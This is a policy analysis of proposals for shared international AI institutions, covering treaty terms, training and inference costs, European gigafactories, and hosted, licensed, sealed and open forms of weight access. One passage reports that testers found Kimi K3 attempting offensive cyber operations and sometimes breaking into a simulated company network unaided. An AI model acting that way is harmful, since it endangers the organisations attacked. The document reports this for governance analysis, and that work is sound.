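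The draft treaty makes a weaker offer of model access than MacAskill's summary, which promises "cheap restricted API access", meaning use of a model through a network connection. The treaty promises only the ability to buy such access, at an unspecified price, and only for models that the institution has decided to open up. A non-member would have no claim on a model that the members kept for themselves.

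The rules on chips could matter even more. Only members would be allowed to buy advanced chips, which the draft defines as those at or above roughly the level of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. As a non-member's existing machines wore out, it would find it harder to run open models at home and would come to depend on the institution's service. The members would also decide, by a two-thirds vote, whether a non-member was still in good standing. A country that lost this status would lose the service and all other AI-related trade at once.

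It could avoid some of this exposure by joining. Once the founders had joined, the treaty would invite all other states, including China, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, although companies would get no vote. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. His treaty would be provisional, and the members would later have to negotiate a definitive one.

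### With or without the United States

MacAskill and Belfield both build their plans around the United States. MacAskill would give it 52 per cent of the equity and half of the computing capacity, arguing that Washington would accept nothing less and that the most likely alternative is American domination without partners. Another 15 per cent of the equity would go to the other eight founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

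Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows that such partners would need a right to new models that did not depend on US approval. MacAskill's plan does not provide one, because deployment would need two-thirds of the votes, which the other shareholders could not reach without the United States. They would gain the power to stop the United States from deploying a model unilaterally, along with technical safeguards against an American seizure of the weights. These protections are important if the main fear is that one country will use AGI to dominate the rest, but they do less for a ministry that wants the latest model.

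The European plan has no American founder, and the Blueprint limits membership to states that cannot sustain frontier development alone, which excludes the United States and China. Washington would have no vote on releasing their models, although it could still restrict the chips. Without the United States, however, either institution would have to catch up with the companies at the frontier instead of absorbing them.

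Whether or not the Frontier AI Collaborative admitted the United States, American export rules would apply to any access it bought from American developers. If the United States issued another order like the one in June 2026, the Collaborative would need an exemption to keep serving its members.

### Who would be left out

Most countries have no frontier developer and too few chips to be attractive partners. The Blueprint selects members for their research talent, data and computing capacity, so a country with little of any of these could at best become a research partner. The European institution might accept it as a partial member if it could pay and met the entry criteria. Under Belfield's scheme, it could import chips after setting up a certified system of AI regulation, which is a considerable task for a small administration.

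The single-developer plans are easier on such a country in one respect, because they ask it to forgo building frontier models, which it was never going to do anyway. It could sign MAGIC's moratorium, give up almost nothing and claim a share of the benefits. It would probably meet MacAskill's conditions without changing its behaviour. Under either plan, though, it would be accepting a permanent place as a customer, since it could not later build a frontier model of its own without permission. Only the Frontier AI Collaborative starts from what these countries need, but that proposal also expresses the most doubt about whether access would help.

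MacAskill admits that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but harder to create, more generous to authoritarian governments and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. He picks several founders for their role in the chip supply chain but leaves out Taiwan, despite its central place in that chain, to make it easier for China to join later.

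### Buying shares instead of joining

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving development to private companies and opening their ownership to investors worldwide. Individuals, pension funds and governments would buy shares, including governments that the United States regards as rivals. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom considers the present situation a rough approximation of this model. He offers it for comparison with the alternatives and says he is not strongly convinced of it.

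Under his scheme, a shareholder's votes need not be proportional to their profits. In one example, anyone in the world can buy basic shares with one vote each. Shares in two other classes carry 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the company could restrict these classes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The holdings of any one foreign country would be limited to perhaps 20 per cent.

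Bostrom prefers this to an international institution partly because it could start at once, without a treaty or a large public budget. The companies' current owners would also resist it less than a government takeover. He doubts that an international laboratory with staff from many countries could keep its secrets or work as fast as a company. Foreign investors would have less reason to sabotage an American project or race against it if they owned part of it.

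He also trusts American property law more than American promises to other states. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and informal agreements are even weaker than treaties. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after it ended, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Britain then had to develop the technology again at great expense.

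Bostrom's argument about fairness uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything). If a fraction *p* of the world's people own something in equal parts and everyone else owns none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans make up about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a US project owned equally by all Americans would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92, so shares are distributed slightly less unequally than ownership of the US project would be.

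This is a fair point against an American national project, but not against a multinational one. By the same formula, an institution that belonged equally to the citizens of its member states would score below 0.90 if those states held more than a tenth of the world's population, as any partnership that included India easily would.

Another objection came from a reader on LessWrong, an online forum that republished the paper, who said the plan would legitimise vast gains for founders and early investors who had added to the risk of a catastrophe. The reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion for fear of adding to that risk. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules, though governments could tax extreme gains more heavily.

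Another reader worried that the people running a company that builds a superintelligent system could steer it towards their own interests at their shareholders' expense. Bostrom answered that officials also abuse their positions. He added that under his model either the company or the host government could stop a dangerous project, whereas only the government could stop one at a government laboratory. But most foreign shareholders would have little influence over the company or the host government. In Bostrom's example, a founder's share could carry a thousand times as many votes as an ordinary share.

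Bostrom conceded that his model is less likely to take hold in China because investors have weaker legal protection there, but he did not think this made the model less desirable. His argument for relying on established property law therefore applies mainly to companies in the United States and countries with similar courts.

Shareholding has a more basic weakness for a government that wants to use a frontier model, because a share entitles its owner to part of the profits and perhaps a vote, but not to use of the model. Bostrom acknowledges that the host government may restrict sales of advanced AI to other countries. A foreign ministry with shares in Anthropic would still have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Property law would probably not have protected that access, because the order did not take shares from their owners.

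Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could hold digital keys to the company's American data centres, which would stop working if enough of those governments withdrew their consent. That might deter the US government from seizing the company, but shutting down the data centres would not give anyone access to a model. He accepts that some countries may prefer an intergovernmental body because it would seem more legitimate and because their profits might escape American tax. He also points out that a government could combine share ownership with a treaty. It could buy shares for the income, but it would still need an agreement with the United States to be sure of using the models.

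## Where would the models come from, and what would they cost?

A seat on the board of a shared institution is of little use unless the institution has a model to offer. The institution could train its own model, pay a company to train one, or license one from its developer and host it. The choice determines who owns the weights and what an outside supplier could later withdraw.

| | Train its own model | Pay a company to train one | Host a licensed model |
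|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the weights | The institution | The institution or the company, depending on the contract | The company |
| What a supplier could withdraw | Future chips, spare parts and software updates | Its engineers' help, and the next model | Updates, later models and the legal right to keep using the copy |
| Why the supplier would agree | Chipmakers want the sale | The company earns a fee even if the model finds few other customers | Fees from customers it might not otherwise reach |
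| Who pays if training fails | The institution | Depends on the contract | The company, before the licence begins |

The institution would have the most control over a model it trained itself, because it would also employ the people who knew how to improve it. It could have the same legal ownership of a model it commissioned. But without the training code, the data and the engineers, it could run that model and might never produce a successor, so the contract would have to cover all three.

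In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield cites the F-35 fighter as a precedent for a joint project between governments and companies. The United States leads the programme, Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors build the aircraft, and allied governments share the cost. An ally's contribution places it in one of three tiers, which determine how much technology it receives and how early it gets its aircraft. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield thinks AI companies would take part willingly only if they could profit. He considers nationalisation very unlikely, partly because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars.

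The leading American developers don't much need such a contract, and it might oblige them to equip a competitor. A smaller company has more to gain. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a European laboratory with a budget of €35 billion, and a contract of that size would be roughly ten times what Mistral raised in its latest round. But a smaller company is less likely to reach the frontier, and the institution would bear much of the risk that it fails.

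Licensing is the quickest route, since the model already exists, but the supplier has the most to lose. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* points out that leading developers protect their methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. If someone stole the weights from the institution, the company could not get its secret back. In 2026 Anthropic let selected foreign organisations use its restricted models but kept the weights. A company might accept the risk of transferring weights for a high enough fee and strict security, provided its home government allowed it. Belfield mentions a military precedent in which British submarines carry American Trident missiles, but the supplier's government wanted that sale.

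### The price of a training run

The Blueprint projects the cost of the most expensive training run and the most expensive computing cluster in each year to 2028, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 2.4 times |
| Leading cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 | 1.9 times |

Each row compounds a starting cost at a past growth rate, taken from 2016 to 2024 for the first row and from 2019 to 2025 for the second. The first row starts from $480 million, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That estimate includes electricity and the share of the hardware's working life used up in training, but not salaries. Multiplying it by 2.4 three times gives $6.6 billion. The second row starts from the purchase price of the chips, servers and network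 that xAI used to train Grok 3.

Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference to the projected cost over three years. If the cost of a run tripled each year, it would reach $13 billion in 2028. The Blueprint repeats Epoch AI's warning that the method behind these figures has significant limitations, and lists forecasts that differ widely from its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the projection for that year. Belfield's range for 2028 is $1 billion to $10 billion, which includes the Blueprint's figure, and his range for 2030 is ten times higher.

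### The price of staying near the frontier

An institution that paid for one successful run would have a frontier model for perhaps a few months. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and the next generation of models, and the Blueprint notes that a leading company may carry out several projects of this size in a year. The Blueprint expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, had alone announced plans to spend more than $100 billion a year. Much of this money pays for serving customers, so a rival would need less for training alone.

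The Centre for Future Generations has published the most detailed budget for a public laboratory. It wanted 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two advanced AI chips, on no more than five campuses. Its itemised costs over three years come to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Superchips, at about €65,000 each | 13 |
| Connections between them | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
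| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Electricity | 1.5 |
| Other operations | 1 |

The Centre's 2024 plan gives a range of €30 billion to €35 billion, and its summary page uses the higher figure. The Centre chose the number of chips to match what leading companies would have by 2026, so a laboratory that opened in 2028 would need more to keep up with them. If leading companies' hardware spending grew at the Blueprint's rate of 1.9 times a year, the €18 billion for chips and connections would rise to about €65 billion by 2028.

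Even that is far below the $500 billion over four years that Anton Leicht estimates for a joint frontier programme, probably in part because the two programmes have different aims. The Centre advises the EU against trying to beat American companies at their current methods, because those companies have more experience, years of confidential research and better infrastructure. It would divide its computers among three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour. A government that wants a general-purpose model on a predictable date would need a different kind of programme.

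### The cost of serving a civil service

The Blueprint notes that its figures cover training but not the computers needed to run the finished model. A training run costs the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion, so each extra partner reduces everyone's share. The cost of running the model rises with every request, so partners save much less by pooling it.

Developers usually charge for inference by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The example below assumes a country with 500,000 officials who each work 220 days a year, and prices of $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. The prices are round numbers, not any supplier's quotation.

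| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per official per day | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens written per official per day | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per official per day | $1.00 | $6.25 |
| Cost for the civil service per year | $110 million | $688 million |

Under light use, each official sends 20 requests a day and attaches several pages to each, much as the labour ministry does with its draft employment law. Under heavy use, officials give the model whole tasks, and it rereads the files at each step.

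Ten members of this size would together pay $1.1 billion a year for light use, about the cost of the Blueprint's leading training run in 2026. For heavy use they would pay $6.9 billion, slightly more than the cost of its leading run in 2028. A budget that covered only training could therefore leave out half the total cost. This example does not include schools, hospitals or private companies.

The totals are proportional to the assumed prices. An institution with its own chips would avoid the supplier's profit margin, but it would have to buy enough chips for the busiest hour of the morning and find other uses for them at night. Prices for a given level of quality fall quickly. The Centre for Future Generations observed that GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI, cost 100 to 200 times less than the previous year's original GPT-4 and seemed to perform about as well. Ministries would benefit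 from such falls only if they accepted last year's quality for most of their work.

A company that already sells its model to the civil service for $110 million a year would lose those sales if it handed over the weights, so it would want a licence fee that at least replaced the lost profit.

### Europe's gigafactories

In October 2025 the United States had AI computing capacity equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI data in the Blueprint. China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. Even if those six countries had stopped all their other AI work and pooled their capacity, they would have had only about a fourteenth of the American total.

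The Blueprint therefore relied on machines that did not yet exist. It expected five EU "gigafactories" to supply more than 100,000 specialised AI chips each by 2027. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU, the public body that buys supercomputers for the EU and participating states, opened the tender for up to seven gigafactories. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) set a minimum of 75,000 H100 equivalents for a moderate-sized site and 100,000 for a larger one. It uses the German machine JUPITER, which has about 24,000, as its benchmark for existing European capacity. If four moderate-sized and three larger sites reached these minimums, they would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, more than half of what the United States had in October 2025. According to Agence Europe, the moderate-sized sites would start with about 25,000 processors and reach 75,000 only in a second phase.

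The AI gigafactory tender was originally due to close on 12 November 2026, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that officials moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. Bidders often wait until the last day, so the lack of bids alone is weak evidence about demand. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027 in a notice of 5 November, because some governments had not finished approving their share of the money. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* later reported an extension to 30 December for the larger sites, to give bidders more time.

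Construction is due to start in 2027, and operators would have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to begin service, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Most of the capacity is therefore unlikely to exist before 2028. At the Blueprint's growth rate, the cost of a leading training run multiplies by 2.4 with each year of delay.

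The sites may also be too small by then. The European Commission estimates that each will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion. In the Blueprint, the leading cluster costs about that much in 2025 or 2026, but $20.6 billion in 2028. A single gigafactory would therefore open about two years behind the leaders in scale, and joining several would bring technical problems.

The governments would not own the sites either. Private consortia will finance and run them, while the EU and 18 member states buy computing time. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them. If the EU bought the maximum and the states only matched it, public purchases would equal about a third of that cost. The EU has committed €1 billion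 so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

The operators must sell the rest of their capacity, and the rules allow American cloud companies to be major customers. Open Future suspects that European demand will be too weak at first to fill the sites. Deutsche Telekom, a potential investor, was also still wary of the economics in November, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Weak demand might help a partnership of states, which could then rent a large block of chips more cheaply. At a busy site, the partnership would have to compete for chips throughout a training run.

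### American chips

The tender requires an EU-controlled company to lead each gigafactory, and data from its core activities must stay in the EU under a member state's jurisdiction. But the main processors will come from the United States, as *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) points out. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, following a trade deal with Washington. The letters make supply more likely, but they also show how much the plan depends on good relations with the American government.

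Installed chips would keep working if supply were cut off, but an institution that could not buy more for its next model would gradually fall behind. One still waiting for its first delivery would have nothing to train on. The Blueprint accepts that the institution's members could reduce this dependence only by investing in semiconductors as well, and its cost projections do not include that investment.

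American companies depend on allied countries in turn. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines, Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. Belfield suggests these countries could build a joint project without the United States, or threaten to, if Washington excluded them from its own. He calls this "very much a second-best alternative" and doubts the threat is fully credible, since the East Asian countries rely on American protection against China. The threat may be enough to win them better terms, but a training programme needs new chips every year and could not easily survive a long dispute.

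### Researchers and data

The Blueprint is more optimistic about recruiting researchers. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and argues that a well-funded project could "call home" many of them. The list comes from Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning". It counts anyone born outside the two countries, which would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years at a company in California, so the figure measures how many researchers might be recruited, not how many would be willing to move. Citations are also a poor guide to engineering skill, because companies keep much of their work on large training runs secret.

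European data on where researchers go are less encouraging. According to the Centre for Future Generations, 71 per cent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13 per cent leave for the United States. The Centre's average of €500,000 per employee is very high for a public laboratory, but some companies offer leading researchers millions of dollars in shares. Money and chips may not be enough. The Blueprint cites Meta, which had plenty of both but in 2025 still seemed to be struggling to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

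Researchers may also want assurance that the project will last. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, credit CERN's success partly to a treaty that secures its funding for decades and to a single site where scientists work together. They argue that the gigafactories are not a "CERN for AI" because a set of computing centres has neither feature. This is a fair objection to treating the gigafactories as a finished institution, but a laboratory founded by treaty could still rent their computers.

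Data should be a smaller obstacle. Most training text is already public, according to the Blueprint, and the expensive part is paying experts to write and label examples. Partners could share that cost and add data their governments and companies hold. But a project has to be large to benefit from this. The Centre criticises ALT-EDIC, a scheme in which 16 EU states aim to train models in their own languages, for spreading less than €100 million among so many participants. It notes that large multilingual models have repeatedly outperformed smaller ones built for a single language.

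### One site or several

Every partner would like a data centre on its own soil, but training works best when the chips are close together. In the usual method, each group of chips works on different text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups must combine their results before any can take the next step. They repeat this many thousands of times, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Sites can combine their results less often, but their copies of the model then drift apart, and the final model may be worse.

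According to the Blueprint, distributed training would let its members pool some of their computers across borders. It cites work by GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol, in which each country kept control of its own data and machines. That work supports the claim that countries can train models together, but the Blueprint gives no evidence that they have done so at frontier scale. The Centre for Future Generations argues that spreading chips across all participating countries would make training unacceptably inefficient. It proposes putting 40,000 superchips at each campus so that each could train a competitive model by itself.

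Under EuroHPC JU's compromise, a gigafactory may have sites in several countries, but at least one must meet the full size requirement. One Nordic and Baltic consortium plans to connect sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, partly to draw on more sources of clean electricity. Partners could similarly train the model at the largest site and use the others for inference and fine-tuning, which need much less communication between sites.

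### Whether a model behind the frontier is worth building

Although the Blueprint is generally optimistic, it says only that existing and planned computers could probably produce frontier models "in the next few years", and that keeping up would probably require "significantly more investments". Delays since then have weakened even the claim about the next few years, because the planned computers will arrive later, when frontier models will be more advanced.

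Proponents of a multinational partnership argue that it need not match American spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier with less money by designing their models more efficiently. A public project would also not have to chase quarterly profits, and it could pursue research that companies neglect. But leading companies can adopt efficient designs too, once they learn of them, and run them on more chips. A new method could put the partnership ahead, though the Centre for Future Generations admits that any sufficiently ambitious approach has a real chance of failing.

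The other reply is that the project would be worthwhile even if it fell short of its goal. The Blueprint says it would still produce skilled staff, good datasets, public services that use AI better, and a stronger position in negotiations. The Centre adds that a failed laboratory could recover some of the money by renting its chips to companies and universities, although the chips would earn less each year as they aged.

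The Centre's own analysis makes this harder to accept for a smaller project. The Centre expects a "winner-takes-most market" in which few people use the second-best model, so a cheap attempt could produce almost nothing of value. That is probably too pessimistic for governments, which can require their ministries to use a model that few would choose on the open market. But a government content with an older model could download one that is about four months behind the best.

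The Blueprint lists benefits of training a model that falls short of the frontier, but concludes that "only by developing frontier-competitive capabilities" would members escape the choice between dependency and weakness. By that standard, training is a gamble on reaching the frontier and staying there. Licensing risks much less, though it depends on a supplier's continued goodwill. An institution could start with licensing while its members decided whether to pay for more.

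## In what form could a member state receive a model?

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes two ways a shared institution could give member states access to a model. Users in every participating state could send their requests to a central service. Alternatively, the institution could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each state, which could fine-tune the model and serve domestic users. A central service carries less risk of theft and misuse, but national operators could answer requests faster, and governments may want to hold the weights regardless of speed.

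Belfield likens the transfer of weights to the shipment of enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations. IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts the fuel, and an equivalent agency would have to check that operators did not copy the weights or fine-tune the model in dangerous ways. The AI inspectors would have the harder job because copying a model leaves the original in place, so they could not detect it by comparing stock with records, as nuclear inspectors can when fuel is missing.

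The institution could also run its service from regional sites, place the weights in a member state inside hardware that hides them from the host, or publish the weights.

### Hosted access from a central site

A member with hosted access can send requests and read the answers. It can also fine-tune the model if the institution offers that service, but the adapted copy stays on the institution's machines. According to *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), the owner of a hosted model can filter users' requests, alter the answers or replace the model without asking, and users cannot verify how the model behaves. A member government could vote on such changes, but its engineers still couldn't examine the weights for a hidden flaw.

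The institution has the most control under this arrangement, and a member that it cuts off has nothing left to run.

Reaching the same hosted model through several providers does not protect a member state from losing access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, businesses that used them through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time. The American order bound the developer, so it made no difference who sold the service. The order also applied export law unusually broadly, because the United States had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export. An institution that hosts a model under an American licence therefore can't assume that keeping the weights where they are will avoid export controls.

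A central site is the easiest form to defend against theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for the highest of five security levels, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The standard requires every system that needs the weights to be inside a "weight enclave", an isolated network with a limit on how much data can leave. The limit works because weights are much larger than answers. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If an enclave could send out only one megabyte per second, a thief using the whole connection would need 32 days to extract the weights. The same connection could carry hundreds of pages of text every second.

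### Hosted access from regional sites

The institution could also keep copies of the weights at several sites run by its own staff. Members would get faster answers, and a damaged cable or a fire at one site would not stop the service. The institution would also depend less on any one host government. It could still cut off any member, including one that hosts a site, unless the host seized the site before staff erased the weights.

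MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" guards against a seizure by the United States in particular. It would spread the data centres across the nine founding states and give all their leaders access to kill switches. If each founder could use the switches alone, however, every member's service would depend on all nine governments choosing not to use them.

Regional sites make updates slower. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires each weight enclave to occupy a single facility and bars direct network connections between enclaves at different facilities. Large transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, so an institution that followed the standard would deliver new models by guarded courier. This is manageable every few months but awkward for weekly corrections.

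Keeping the number of sites small would also make it easier to monitor all use of a model. This requires monitoring every copy, since even one hidden copy could be used undetected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that such monitoring may be possible only if the weights are confined to a few very secure places. It also warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

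### Weights held by a licensed operator

A licensed operator has the file itself. It can fine-tune the model as it likes, let national researchers inspect it, and keep serving ministries if the connection to the institution fails. The institution knows only what the operator reports and what inspectors find. It can withdraw the licence, refuse technical help and withhold the next model, but the existing copy will keep working.

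The operator needs suitable machines as well as the file. Moonshot AI recommends linked groups of at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would pay from tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars for enough capacity to serve its government and critical infrastructure. They advise governments to store fallback models locally and buy machines that can run them, since a government may also lose access to a copy hosted by someone else.

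A state can hold a model's weights and still depend on foreign parties to run it. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) gives examples of locally hosted models that need a foreign login service, a key kept by an outside party, or a connection that reports on their use. If any of these stops working, the model may stop too. Before accepting a model, a government would need to identify all such dependencies, including who signs the software updates and who has administrator access. It could then disconnect the system from outside networks and check whether it still works.

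Theft becomes harder to prevent as the number of operators grows. Suppose each operator has a 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With ten operators, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is illustrative. In practice, some operators would have weaker security than others, and a thief would probably target the weakest.

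The best-known leak of this kind happened in 2023, after Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. A week later, anyone could download the weights through a file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023, *Democratising AI*). A few national operators in guarded data centres should protect a model better than LLaMA's recipients did, but a single leak could still make the weights available to anyone. Every member would then lose the exclusive access it had paid for, and a company that had licensed the model to the institution would lose its trade secret.

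The institution could at least try to find out whose copy had leaked. Cheng and colleagues propose a system that marks models with "fingerprints", distinctive responses that the owner can use to recognise a copy. The system also imposes financial penalties, such as the loss of a deposit, on users who break the terms. An institution could give each operator a differently marked copy and require a deposit from its government. This would give operators a reason to be careful, but it works only after a leak and would not bring the weights back.

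### How sealed deployment works

Sealed deployment would place a model in a member's own territory without giving the member a readable copy. It relies on confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that this technology could let developers run closed models on hardware they do not own while keeping control of the weights.

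On an ordinary computer, the operating system and any administrator who controls it can read the memory of any program. A processor with a trusted execution environment encrypts a protected area of memory with keys that the operating system never has. Most AI computation runs on separate graphics chips, so the protection must cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts all data passing between the main processor and the graphics chips, and between one graphics chip and another.

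The institution must also know that it is dealing with a genuine sealed machine and not with a program that imitates one. Attestation provides this assurance. A delivery could go as follows:

1. The institution ships the weights in encrypted form, so the file is useless without a key.
2. When the machine starts, its hardware measures the software that it has loaded. The result is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
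3. The hardware signs this number with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer.
4. The institution checks that the signature is genuine and that the number matches software it has approved.
5. If both checks succeed, the institution sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The machine can then decrypt the weights there and run the model.

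The host can also use attestation to protect itself. A labour ministry, for example, could check that the machine runs the agreed software and that it does not send the ministry's draft laws back to the institution. But attestation only identifies the software, so engineers from both sides would have to examine the code beforehand to decide whether it was trustworthy. The host still could not inspect the weights.

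The institution could use the same method at its central site to promise members that its own staff could not read their requests. It would then have to do any screening inside the protected area, under rules that members had seen.

How well a sealed model protects a member from being cut off depends on how long the key lasts. If the machine must renew its key every day, the institution can stop it within a day. If the key lasts for a year, the member has up to a year to find a replacement, but the institution may have to wait that long to stop misuse. The machine would need a clock that the host could not turn back and a way to prevent the host from restoring an earlier state in which the key was still valid. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Keyfort, a research system that provides both, along with secure software updates. However, it is built for RISC-V, an open processor design,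 and not for the chips that run frontier models.

### Where the seal could fail

The greatest difficulty is that the host has physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that trusted execution environments are not designed to be secure against someone with such access, so a buyer has to judge the site separately. Commercial services therefore combine a chipmaker's hardware with a cloud company that guards the building. In a sealed deployment, the guards may work for the government that the seal is supposed to keep out. The institution could send its own guards, but then it would be running something close to a regional site.

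Researchers also disagree about whether Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the older H100 leaves its memory unprotected and that Blackwell encrypts it, although no cloud company then offered Blackwell in confidential mode for testing. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that both generations control who may read this memory but leave the model weights in it unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Whether the memory is encrypted matters much more to an institution that distrusts its host than to a bank renting machines from a cloud company.

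Gekker and colleagues judge that trusted execution environments "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". Even the most advanced versions rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing, but the conflict of interest they disclose mostly concerns their recommendations on testing and auditing.

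A member state could receive a model in a "secure weight module", a proposed tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing internally. It would have no operating system for an attacker to exploit and would accept only a few kinds of command. The complete device is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against state attackers would alone take 18 months to four years.

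Sealed hardware would not remove the dependence on chipmakers either. According to Gekker and colleagues, the manufacturer controls the keys by default in present systems. For most advanced AI chips, the manufacturer is American. If a manufacturer stopped vouching for a country's machines, the institution could no longer be sure they were genuine.

Cheng and colleagues have studied whether software could control the use of a downloaded model without special hardware. In their scheme, anyone could download the model, but it would answer well only if the owner had issued a permission code for that request. To be secure, the check for the code would have to be built into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would ruin the model, because a user with the full file could delete a check placed in front of the model. They expect this to take years of research.

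They also show that no such scheme can be perfect, because a user can train a copy on the model's answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, the copy will probably be accurate once the number of answers, *N*, satisfies

*N* ≥ *C* (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

Here *d* measures the complexity of the model, *ε* is the error the copier will tolerate, *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure and *C* is a constant. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of answers. The formula leaves out the computing power needed to learn from the answers, which could be enormous for a frontier model. Hosted access has the same weakness, but it lets the institution watch for users who seem to be collecting answers and limit how many they receive.

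For now, a seal offers useful protection against careless administrators and ordinary criminals, but relying on it against a host government determined to take the weights would be unwise. It therefore suits members that the institution already trusts with the weights, as a safeguard against accidents.

### Open weights

If the institution releases a model with open weights, members can download, run, inspect and fine-tune it without asking anyone, but so can everyone else. The institution no longer has to protect the weights from theft, but it also loses the ability to make sure flaws are fixed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that a developer can issue a repaired version but can't make anyone install it, and that people who want to exploit the flaw will have reason to keep the old one. The paper recommends that if a model could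 cause extreme harm, developers first consider more limited forms of access or release it in stages.

Their warning was about future models, but Kimi K3 has made it more immediate. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the British and American government testing bodies assessed the model in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The testers also found that it could sometimes break into a simulated, weakly defended company network without human help.

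Open models can still be subject to some supervision, because the largest ones need so many chips that most users will reach them through specialised companies, which can keep logs and limit use. Woodward and Rogoyski take this point from an association of American start-ups that was arguing against restrictions on publishing weights. The point is fair for ordinary users, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could buy its own machines.

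In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on access to Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, since websites may stop offering them.

### What each form gives up

Theft of a frontier model does about the same damage wherever it happens. The forms in which a member state could receive a model differ mainly in how many sites need guarding and who guards them.

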